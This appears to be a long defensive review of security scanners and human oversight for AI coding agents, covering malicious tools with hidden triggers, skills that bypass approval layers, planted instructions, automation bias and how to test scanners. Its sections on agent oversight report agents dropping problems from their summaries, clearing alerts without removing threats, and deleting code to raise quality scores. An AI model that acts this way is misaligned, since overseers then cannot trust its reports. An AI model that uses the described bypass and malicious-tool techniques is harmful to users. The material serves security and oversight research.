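Some attackers may offer their own scanner or take over one that people already use. A scanner is a good disguise because it has an obvious reason to read code, commands and messages. Hu and colleagues point out that an installed tool inherits the agent's access to files, which may include its memory and stored passwords. A malicious scanner could copy these, or it could report accurately on everything except the attacker's own code. It could also do damage with false alarms, since models readily removed the network setting that the BaxBench tasks required.

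Agents can't be relied on to notice malicious tools. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that extend themselves with tools from the internet. The agents failed to identify and reject malicious tools nearly 93% of the time. Malicious add-ons are already circulating, and a study cited by Wang and colleagues identified 157 malicious skills.

A trial period offers limited protection, because a malicious tool can work correctly until a particular condition occurs. If the condition applied to one scan in 10,000, a trial of 500 scans would have a 95% chance of missing it. If the attacker controls the condition, it may never occur during a trial.

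*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trust-Bench, a benchmark of this behaviour with 1,970 episodes. The episodes include both malicious tools and harmless counterparts with the same interface. In each episode, the agent makes three trial calls and then proposes a final call. A malicious tool causes harm only if the final call meets a hidden condition, such as exporting data with a safety check switched off. A defence has to decide whether to allow that call.

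Their own defence, VISTA-Guard, first summarises the trial calls by counting warnings, mismatched results and cases where the tool returned a different object from the one requested. It then adds the details of the proposed call, and a specially trained language model estimates the risk.

| Defence | Malicious calls accepted | Normal calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard with Mistral-7B | 4.2% | 5.0% |
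| VISTA-Guard with Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 18.8% |
| Simple text classifier with the same input | 9.1% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, given the full record | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| Keyword rules | 93.3% | 1.5% |
| ToolShield, GuardAgent and another model judge | 100% | 0% |

The last three defences accepted every call, malicious or not. GPT-5.4 rejected normal calls slightly more often than malicious ones, so its rejections weren't evidence of an attack.

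VISTA-Guard needed to see both the proposed call and the trial calls. When the Llama version saw only the proposed call, it accepted 4.5% of malicious calls but rejected 89.0% of normal ones. When it saw only the trial calls, it accepted 12.8% of malicious calls and rejected 41.1% of normal ones.

On 9,216 episodes with unfamiliar kinds of tools, VISTA-Guard accepted 2.4% of malicious calls and rejected 25.5% of normal ones. ToolShield did almost as well, accepting 8.3% of malicious calls and rejecting 26.7% of normal ones, so VISTA-Guard's large advantage on Trust-Bench may not carry over to other tools. If 1% of calls were malicious, about 16% of the best VISTA-Guard version's rejections would be correct on Trust-Bench, compared with about 4% with unfamiliar tools.

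The defence also depends on the malicious tool showing detectable signs of an attack. In the paper's worked example, two of the three trial calls produced a warning about inconsistent data. A more careful attacker might leave no such sign, and Yan and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapted to VISTA-Guard. A scanner that falsely reports threats as safe could be even harder to detect, because a false all-clear looks the same as a true one unless something else checks the scanned item.

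### Gaps in approval layers

Many agents have an approval layer, software that checks proposed actions against a policy and can block them or ask the user. It should limit the damage from a malicious add-on, but only if every dangerous action passes through it.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 11 open-source agents. They analysed each agent's code to find paths by which text in a skill could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file. For each path, they wrote a skill containing a unique marker, then ran the agent. They counted a vulnerability only if the marker reached the operation and the harm occurred. Of the 104 vulnerabilities, 49 let a skill run commands, 27 let it expose files and 22 let it change files. Most of the rest involved network requests.

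The main tests used permissive settings. Eight of the agents, which accounted for 89 of the vulnerabilities, had approval layers that users could configure. With the strictest settings that still allowed the agent to run unattended, 31 of the 89 remained exploitable. In some of these cases, the agent reached the operation by a path that bypassed the policy check, and in others the policy didn't cover the operation. The approval layer explicitly blocked some of the other attacks, so it does work when it covers an action and the software checks it.

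Ordinary skills can also trigger these paths. The researchers installed 633 real skills, and 25.1% of 2,963 runs triggered one of these paths. The skills weren't necessarily malicious, but small edits turned 15 of them into complete attacks. All the tests used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the number of successful attacks could differ with another model.

Wang and colleagues recommend that each skill declare its capabilities at installation and that the software track the skill's origin while it runs. They also recommend checking the details of each action at a point that all execution paths share. An enforced scan would then be attached to the operation that runs commands rather than to one of the several tools that lead to it.

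### Restricting and vetting a scanner

A builder can start by giving the scanner as little access as possible. A simple code scanner can run in an isolated container with a copy of one file, no network connection and no passwords. That would prevent most of the 13 behaviours in MalTool, although the scanner could still waste computing time or return a false result. The restriction is harder to apply to a scanner that follows data through a whole project, and impossible for one that runs on a vendor's server, because the code has to be sent there.

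Pinning a scanner means installing one exact version and reviewing each update before accepting it. This protects against a later compromise but doesn't help if the chosen version was already malicious. A pinned scanner also stops receiving rules for new threats unless the builder updates the rules separately. The vendor of a remote service can change its code without the user installing anything, so pinning the local connector provides little protection.

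ToolGuardian vets each tool before installation and then decides whether to authorise each call. Vetting uses up to four kinds of evidence: the tool's description, a record of its requests to the operating system, its effects in a simulated run, and its source code. ToolGuardian then applies fixed logical rules to reject the tool, admit it or admit it with restrictions. Ravindran and Deochake tested the rules on 8 harmless tools and 8 malicious versions of real tools.

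| Evidence used | Malicious tools rejected, of 8 | Harmless tools rejected, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 5 |
| Adding operating-system requests | 5 | 0 |
| Adding effects in a simulated run | 6 | 0 |
| Adding source code | 7 | 2 |

The description alone did not help tell the two groups apart. The third level was the most accurate, with 14 of 16 decisions correct, but all 8 harmless tools received restrictions at that level, as did the 2 malicious tools that passed. Source code can reveal behaviour that a tool hides during a trial, but it also exposed powerful functions in legitimate administrative tools, which led to the two mistaken rejections. With only 16 tools, one different decision would change the accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

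After installation, ToolGuardian checks each call against the current task and earlier actions. In one example, a tool that reads a database and a tool that updates a GitHub project were each acceptable alone, but the rules blocked their use in sequence because private records would have flowed to an outside service. A scanner that checked each call separately would have missed this risk.

ToolGuardian classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, but Ravindran and Deochake had designed the scenarios together with the rules, so this mainly shows that the rules worked as intended. To test whether tracking sequences of calls helps, they removed the tracking from a version written as ordinary code. Without it, that version wrongly allowed 4 of the 8 multi-step scenarios but still classified all 12 single calls correctly. They have not tested longer sequences.

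Ravindran and Deochake also assume that outside tools can't tamper with ToolGuardian itself. This must also be true of any other enforced scanner, so the builder should keep the scanner's program, rules and update settings where neither the agent nor any add-on can change them.

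## Where self-checks fit in human oversight

A scan can help an agent write better code but give the people who oversee the agent little evidence for deciding how far to trust its work. Suppose the agent finishes the customer-lookup application described earlier and reports that it scanned the code and fixed the only problem. The user can't tell from this report whether the agent scanned the final version, which rules the scanner applied, or whether the agent dismissed other alerts. If the check was optional, the agent may not have run it at all.

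An agent needs some freedom to overrule alerts, or it may break working code in response to false alarms, as models did on BaxBench. But that freedom makes the scan weaker evidence, since someone who reads only the agent's summary can't tell a sound dismissal from a mistaken one. Agents also leave problems out of their summaries, as they usually did when Yang and colleagues gave them false tool results. An agent that can query a check repeatedly may also start aiming to pass it, which is a reason to keep another check that the agent can't query.

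### From the self-check to the log

A builder can keep the self-check and add further stages that produce evidence for people. For the customer application, the sequence could look like this:

1. The agent scans its code as it writes, repairs the unsafe database query and scans again. The raw report goes to the agent.
2. When the agent finishes, the surrounding software scans the final version. The agent can't skip or configure this scan, and it has no permission to publish the application itself. The raw report goes to the software that enforces the result and to the people responsible for the project.
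3. A person decides whether to publish the application, because publishing it would expose real customer records. This reviewer sees the raw report from the separate scan, the user's original request and the exact version awaiting approval.
4. The software stores the reports, the version they cover and the person's decision in a log that the agent can't edit. Auditors can read the raw reports there later.

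*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) combines a separate check, a human decision and a log in one layer between an agent and its tools. When the agent proposes a tool call, the layer suspends the agent, compares all the text in the call with 22 patterns for known dangers, such as SQL injection and leaked passwords, and then applies the builder's policies. It allows calls with low or medium risk, blocks calls that violate a policy, and holds high-risk calls for up to five minutes so that a person can decide. The reviewer sees the tool's name, the full details of the call and the signs of risk.

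Each log entry has a digital signature and a fingerprint of the previous entry, so anyone who later changes an entry breaks the chain. This protects the record from tampering, but it can't correct a scan result that was wrong when the software stored it.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a set that its developers assembled from known techniques. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all 6 of them database queries, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. With only 48 attacks tested, the true miss rate could still be about 6% even for similar attacks, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns may miss new variants. AEGIS also covers only calls that pass through it, and some attacks in the skills study worked by bypassing the approval layer.

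GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a similar separation for agents that work on software projects. The agent runs in a job that can read the project but can't change it. A second job checks the agent's proposed comments and code changes for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, and returns true or false for each type of threat, with reasons. A third job, which has write permission, applies the changes only if the second job finds no threat. If the second job fails to run properly, the workflow stops. The reasons for a block appear in that job's error message, so people can read them without relying on the agent's account.

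By default, the detection job uses the same AI engine as the agent. It examines the proposal separately from the agent's own job, which may reduce self-attribution bias, but it can still share the agent's blind spots. A builder can choose a different engine or add a rule-based scanner such as Semgrep. A single setting turns detection off, so the builder has to protect the workflow's configuration from the agent. The documentation gives no detection rates.

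### How much a second layer adds

Suppose a scanner misses 10% of threats and a reviewer working alone misses 20%. If both examine everything, either can stop a threat, and their misses are independent, then 10% × 20% = 2% of threats get through. But if a clean report makes the reviewer less careful, so that they miss 60% of the threats the scanner missed, then 10% × 60% = 6% get through. That is still far fewer than the 20% the reviewer would miss without a scanner.

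A reviewer with a weaker scanner can do worse than a reviewer alone. The table uses the recall figures Firouzi and Ghafari measured for Semgrep and CodeQL. The reviewer's miss rates are the hypothetical ones above, and in this example the reviewer stops every threat the scanner flags.

| Scanner | Recall | Threats that get through if the reviewer stays careful | Threats that get through if a clean report relaxes the reviewer |
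|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 20% | n/a |
| Example above | 90% | 2% | 6% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 9% | 28% |
| CodeQL | 34% | 13% | 40% |

With these reviewers, a scanner needs a recall above about 67% for its clean reports to do more good than harm. A builder whose scanner falls below that could ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the scan result.

These calculations assume that the reviewer examines everything. In a system with pending decisions, the reviewer sees only the actions that the scanner flags, so the 10% of threats that the scanner misses go ahead without review. If the reviewer then approves 20% of the flagged threats, another 18% get through, making 28% in total. Blocking every flagged action would let through only 10%. The reviewer helps here by approving legitimate actions that the scanner flagged by mistake. To catch threats that the scanner missed,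 the builder has to send some unflagged actions for review as well, such as all irreversible ones.

### How clean reports affect reviewers

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research in aviation and task monitoring found that this bias leads people to follow incorrect advice and to overlook problems that a system fails to flag.

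Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same chest X-rays with and without results from a simulated AI system. When X-rays showed cancer but the system labelled them normal, the radiologists missed 2.7% without the system's results and 20.7% to 33.0% with them. Case difficulty can't explain the change, because the same radiologists read the same X-rays both ways. But the estimates are rough, because they come from five radiologists and only four such X-rays.

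Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were always right in a first set of cases, then wrong for 12 of the 40 test cases.

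The evidence from software is less direct. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found that reviewers who received an automated review focused mostly on the parts of the code it commented on. The paper recommends using automated reviews only after a manual inspection, although this saves no time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same experiment, in which automated reviews increased the number of minor issues that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones. In a survey for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), one developer worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already reported every issue.

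Replacing the human reviewer with a model doesn't remove the problem. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to judge whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable and gave them notes from a static analyser, some of which they had falsified. False assurances that a safety check existed reduced detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models often looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. The models on BaxBench did give in to a false alarm, but they could not have discovered that it was false by reading the code.

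Instructions in the prompt didn't reliably make the models more sceptical of assurances. Liu and Gao had more success using a separate model call to check each note against the code, then showing the auditing model which notes had failed. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. The gain for a second model was smaller and could be due to chance.

### Approval fatigue

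People also become less careful when they have to approve too many actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are probably safe, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they look more closely at a few large decisions than at many small ones.

The test with paid testers described earlier provides stronger evidence. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose data is at risk.

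Anthropic found that users start 25% of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

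Past approvals are weak evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. One interviewee refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusal. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) adds that a careful review and a rubber stamp look the same in a log that contains only accept or reject decisions. The log should also record what the reviewer saw and how long they took.

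Even a small number of well-chosen prompts may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Each participant worked under one of three arrangements.

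| Arrangement | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows routine actions and refers the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A scanner with perfect recall would have done no better with these reviewers. Participants who set rules mostly chose to be asked each time, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, since at least 84% of those asked in each group approved a call to the airport. The result is a better guide to how people judge minor overreach than to how they would respond to a clear security threat.

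### What the reviewer needs to see

A prompt that describes only the next action can leave out why that action is dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, so the request looks harmless.

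They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
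| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last version quoted the user's restriction and stated that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It linked this statement to the recorded events but gave no verdict. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two versions could be due to chance.

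The software took these facts from its own record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's account of them. But Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could itself cause automation bias, and the volunteers saw only correct summaries. In a separate test, the software that would produce such summaries detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so its summaries would sometimes leave out the most important fact.

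### Replacing approvals with automated checks

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with the two-stage guardrail model described earlier. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

The guardrail model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations because the agent could use them to lead the guardrail model to a bad decision, and the results because they might contain planted instructions. The software involves a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and it ends the session if no person is available.

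The main argument for this design is that people stop so few dangerous commands. In the test with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. The testers would also have added little as a second layer. According to the published counts, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. The testers hadn't seen auto mode's verdicts, so automation bias can't explain the shared misses. Some commands may have been harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

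Automated blocking also worked well in Hossain and colleagues' system tests. Two agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs without blocking, and in 6 and 7 with it. With blocking, each agent also completed 4 fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

Some of the other evidence for auto mode is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. In an outside test of prompt injection, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had little room to improve the result.

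The case for keeping human reviewers is strongest where they would examine every action carefully. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who do this. In most of the misses Anthropic studied, the guardrail model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up a code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The user is often the best judge of what they meant. Individual reviewers also make different mistakes, whereas an attacker who gets past a shared guardrail model may be able to use the same method against many customers.

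Comparisons with ordinary permission prompts may also underestimate how well people can review actions, because better prompts reduced unsafe approvals by more than half in Hossain and colleagues' study. At 33 seconds per decision, reviewing 100 such prompts would take 55 minutes, while reviewing 5 would take less than 3 minutes. The evidence therefore supports automating routine approvals and giving people more information about the few actions that could do serious damage. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

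*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one way to divide the work. Fixed rules first block actions that are never acceptable, other rules approve low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The rules depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. Hossain and colleagues suggest that cases should also go to a person when the monitoring software lacks the evidence to decide, with a clear statement of what evidence is missing.

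### Over-reliance under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the designers of high-risk AI systems to make sure people can oversee those systems effectively. Providers, the organisations that supply the systems, must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the European Commission's *Article 14* describes as the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. An agent's self-check can't meet these requirements alone, because they concern what people can understand and do.

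Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. But a provider could warn reviewers about over-reliance without improving the presentation of the evidence or the number of prompts, both of which made a large difference in the studies above. Laux and Ruschemeier also describe an asymmetric division of responsibility between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A company that adds a scanner to someone else's agent would therefore need to work out which of them must inform and train the reviewers.

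The duty doesn't apply yet. According to an online copy of *Article 14* that reflects the 2026 amendment, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants. For high-risk AI covered by Annex I, which concerns products such as medical devices, it starts on 2 August 2028. An agent that writes code for an ordinary website would usually fall outside both groups.

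## How to test whether a scanner helps

A team can test a scanner by running its agent on the same tasks with and without the scanner and judging the results independently. But besides alerts, the scanner gives the agent another chance to revise its work, a reminder that security matters, and sometimes a false all-clear. The trial needs extra conditions to separate these effects.

### Six versions of the same tasks

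1. Collect tasks from the agent's normal work, including some with a known threat, and write hidden tests of function and security for each. Do this before anyone switches the scanner on.
2. Fix the model version, the other tools and the limit on model calls. Put the same request for secure work in every prompt, so that the scanner doesn't get credit for a reminder.
3. Run every task under all the conditions below, in random order over the same days, in an isolated environment where no message or payment is real.
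4. Apply the hidden tests with the same settings throughout. Anyone who checks results by hand shouldn't know which condition produced them.

Random order and constant settings avoid the problems that confounded Zhao and Lin's DeputyBench comparison.

| Condition | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| No scanner | One attempt at the task |
| Self-review | A request to check and revise its own work, without a scanner |
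| Optional scanner | A scanner that it may call |
| Enforced scanner | A scan of every relevant output or action, with the report returned |
| Always clean | The enforced arrangement, but every report says that the scan found nothing |
| Planted false alarms | The enforced scanner, plus alerts on things the task requires |

The difference in results between the enforced scanner and no scanner is the total effect of installing it. Comparing the enforced scanner with self-review shows what the alerts add to a second attempt, provided both have the same limit on model calls. This control matters because extra attempts alone often improve results. Kadam compared 66 published techniques for improving code with simply generating several programs and choosing the best. On their main target, 51 of the techniques beat a single attempt. When the number of calls was matched, only 1 beat generating several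 programs by more than the margin of error, which is about what chance would produce.

The always-clean condition separates the effect of having a scanner from the effect of what it reports. If the agent releases more threats in this condition than with no scanner, the reassurance is probably making it less careful. If it releases fewer, some of the benefit comes from the tool's presence or description rather than its alerts. Comparing the optional and enforced scanners shows what the team gains or loses by letting the agent decide when to scan.

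Planted false alarms need care because the agent writes something different each time, so the team can't know in advance which lines will be harmless. The team can attach the alert to something the task explicitly requires, such as a network setting or a payment the user asked for. If the required item is missing from the result, the agent probably obeyed the alert. Comparing runs that have planted false alarms with runs that use the ordinary enforced scanner shows how much damage false alarms do.

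### What to record

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Real threats released | Dangerous outputs or actions that got past every check, according to the security oracle |
| Harmless tasks completed | Share of tasks without a threat in which the agent did what the user asked |
| Combined rate | Share of all tasks whose result works and is secure |
| Calls to the scanner | Share of dangerous actions scanned and share of harmless actions scanned, in the optional condition |
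| Response to true alerts | Share that the agent acted on, and share that it repaired without breaking the result |
| Response to false alerts | Share that the agent obeyed, and share that led to damage |
| Cost | Input and output tokens, elapsed time and minutes of human review per task |

The success rate should cover all tasks, including those where the agent refused, crashed or returned nothing. Otherwise, a scanner that makes the agent give up on difficult tasks would appear to improve the rate.

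The team should also report dangerous and harmless tasks separately. A trial needs many dangerous tasks to measure the scanner's effect, so threats will be much more common in it than in normal use. Suppose half the trial tasks contain a threat, and the scanner raises success by 40 percentage points on those tasks but lowers it by 2 points on the harmless ones. Overall success in the trial would rise by 19 points. If only 1% of real tasks contain a threat, the same scanner would lower overall success by about 1.6 points. The scanner might still be worth using if a released threat does far more harm than a failed task. The team can check this by putting the measured response rates into the net-benefit formula given earlier.

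### Why the scanner can't also be the judge

An agent that revises its work until the scanner's alerts stop will do well on a count of those alerts, whether or not the work is secure. In tests by Lunghi and colleagues, an independent oracle confirmed only 2 of the 12 significant gains measured by alert count.

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) report in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* that static analysers overstated security by 7 to 21 times, and that 37% to 60% of "secure" outputs didn't work. They tested PromSec and two methods that change how a model writes code: SVEN, which adds a learned prefix to the model's input, and SafeCoder, which trains the model further on secure code. They scored the Python programs separately with CodeQL and with unit tests that check both function and security. Each percentage below is a share of all the programs a method should have produced.

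| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | Working and secure according to the tests | Ratio | Not working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 11.4 | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 21.6 | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 7.4 | 60.0% |

The ratios compare a security test with a test of both security and function, so they reflect broken programs as well as missed vulnerabilities. Among the programs that ran, about 17%, 8% and 33% passed the tests. If CodeQL flagged the programs that ran about as often as the others, it overstated their security by roughly 3 to 11 times.

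The 37% to 60% figure also needs correcting because it's a share of all expected programs, not just those that passed CodeQL's security checks. The published percentages imply that 44% to 69% of the programs that passed didn't work, depending on the method.

These multiples are rough. The share of working and secure programs was higher when Tessa and colleagues required every analyser, a language model and the unit tests to agree than when they used the unit tests alone (10.2% against 3.0% for SafeCoder). A stricter rule can't pass more programs, so at least one set of figures must contain an error or use a different definition. The models were also old, including CodeLlama-7B and GPT-3.5.

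Code can pass a scanner and still be exploitable. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) scanned 1,355 Python samples with Bandit and Semgrep, and 654 passed both. Running the code confirmed exploitable vulnerabilities in more than one in eight of those. The true share could be higher, since a failed attack doesn't prove that code is safe. But most of the confirmed cases came from one of the paper's three datasets, so the rate may not apply to ordinary code.

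A static analyser can work reasonably well for judging results when its rules match the weaknesses under test. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), CodeQL's results agreed with manual inspection on 37 of 40 programs. It used 41 rules, 12 of them written for specific test scenarios. Even then, the team should keep at least one test that the agent never sees.

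Hidden tests can be wrong too. *AuraForge* (2026) compared human-written security tests with automatically generated ones. On 82 tasks where both sets checked whether an attack had succeeded, the human-written tests wrongly failed 12.7% of secure solutions and the generated ones 3.1%. Many tests accepted only one exact result, such as a particular error message, so they rejected solutions that blocked the attack in another way. A better test checks that the attacker did not achieve their goal, for example that no secret appears in the output.

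Tests that wrongly fail good solutions can make a real gain look smaller. If a scanner raised the true combined rate from 50% to 60% and the tests wrongly failed 12.7% of good solutions both with and without the scanner, the measured gain would be 8.7 points instead of 10.

People who check the oracle need written criteria. The two engineers who checked the judge for Lunghi and colleagues disagreed mainly because one was stricter, calling only 17 of the 50 programs secure while the other called 30 secure. Discussing a few examples before labelling the rest might have reduced their disagreement.

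### Deciding whether the difference is real

Because every condition uses the same tasks, the team can compare results task by task. Suppose it runs 200 tasks without a scanner and then with an enforced one. Of these, 80 succeed both times and 80 fail both times. The scanner turns 30 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures, so the combined rate rises from 45% to 55%.

McNemar's test uses only the tasks whose result changed. If the scanner had no effect, about as many should change in each direction. With b improvements and c losses, the statistic is:

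(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. For a value of 10, p is about 0.002, so a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in 1,000 trials if the scanner had no effect. With a 95% margin of error, the gain is between about 4 and 16 points.

Now suppose 18 tasks improve and 10 get worse. The gain is 4 points and the statistic is 64 / 28, or about 2.3, with p about 0.13. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 9, so the trial shows neither that the scanner helps nor that it is useless. If tasks kept improving and getting worse at the same rates, the team would need about 680 tasks in total for an 80% chance of a significant result.

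The 3.84 threshold is an approximation that is less accurate when few tasks change. Lunghi and colleagues used an exact version of the test, which gives p-values of about 0.002 and 0.18 for the two examples. They also applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when a study makes several comparisons. With five comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.01, the next below 0.0125, and so on. The team should choose its main comparison before the trial so that it isn't tempted to report whichever one looks best.

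Repeating each task helps because agents vary between runs, but running 200 tasks three times doesn't produce 600 independent results. The team can average each task's runs first and then compare the averages.

### Setting an alert threshold for a whole run

A scanner that gives danger scores needs a threshold for raising an alert. The threshold has to be chosen with the whole run in mind, because false alarms accumulate across steps. If a threshold flags 5% of harmless actions and the errors are independent, about 64% of harmless 20-step runs will trigger at least one alert.

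Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, control the false-alarm rate over the whole run. They released the method in December 2025 for detecting agents that are heading for a wrong answer. Their thresholding step could work for a scanner like this:

1. Collect runs that an independent check has found harmless, and have the scanner score every step.
2. Keep only the highest score from each run, since a run triggers an alert if any step exceeds the threshold.
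3. Sort those highest scores and set the threshold near the top of the list.

Suppose a team has 200 harmless runs and wants at most 5% of harmless runs to trigger an alert. To be 95% confident of meeting that target, it has to set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, which only 4 of the runs exceed. A threshold that 10 runs exceed would meet the target on this sample, but the sample's scores might be unusually low by luck. The method needs at least 59 harmless runs for a 5% target, or 299 for a 1% target. With fewer, it never raises an alert.

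This step is necessary even when the scores are well calibrated. Suppose a checker estimates each run's chance of success, and its estimates are right on average. Of 20,000 runs, 19,800 get an estimate of 0.5% and 200 get 50%, so 99 runs in the large group succeed and 100 in the small one. Stopping every run with an estimate below 1% would stop 99 of the 199 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of about 50%.

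E-valuator also replaces the checker's latest score with a ratio. At each step, it estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. To learn this ratio, it needs examples of both kinds of run, separate from those used to set the threshold. A few hundred runs in total were enough in the experiments.

The ratio made the method much better at catching failures. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Sadhuka and colleagues set a 40% limit on false alarms. E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs with a false-alarm rate of 31%. Applying the same thresholding step to the checker's own scores caught 36%, with a false-alarm rate of 12%. Using the checker's scores without that step caught 84% but stopped 60% of the successful runs.

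A limit of 40% would be far too high for most security scanners. All six datasets were about mathematics or answering questions, and Sadhuka and colleagues mention detecting harmful runs only as a possible future use. The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed threats. It holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so a team should set a new threshold after changing the model, the tools or the kind of task.

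### Signs of trouble after deployment

A trial can't cover every task the agent will meet, and the agent, the scanner's rules and the attackers can all change after it ends. The team should keep recording the same measures and agree in advance how to respond when a measure changes.

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts fall but incidents don't | The agent clears alerts without removing threats, or threats have moved beyond the rules | Test a random sample of clean outputs with the independent oracle |
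| Fewer harmless tasks succeed, mostly after alerts | The agent obeys false alarms | Find the rule responsible and filter or disable it |
| The agent calls an optional scanner less often | The agent skips scans as the prompt or tasks change | Enforce the scan for high-risk actions |
| The agent dismisses more alerts | More false alarms, or weaker justifications | Have a person check a sample of dismissals |
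| Alerts jump after an update | A new rule conflicts with normal work | Restore the old version and test the new one on saved harmless outputs |
| Scans per task and costs rise | The agent is stuck in a repair loop | Limit the number of repairs, then stop and tell the user |
| Actions have no matching scan result | The scanner crashed, or the action bypassed it | Block high-risk actions until the scan works |

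Fewer alerts don't always mean that an agent's output has improved. In the studies that Kadam reviewed, human reviewers rejected some fixes that passed CodeQL, and some programs earned perfect maintainability scores because the model had deleted code. One group found that a model trained only to improve quality scores learned to produce empty programs or comments. A team that tunes its agent's prompt to reduce alerts could cause a milder version of the same problem.

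Real incidents are usually too rare and discovered too late to reveal such a change quickly. The team can get an earlier warning by regularly planting known threats in isolated copies of the agent's work and counting how many the scanner catches. If it catches all of 59 planted threats, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar ones. The team should change the planted threats each time and include variants of recent incidents, because a scanner can keep catching every threat in an old set while missing newer attacks.
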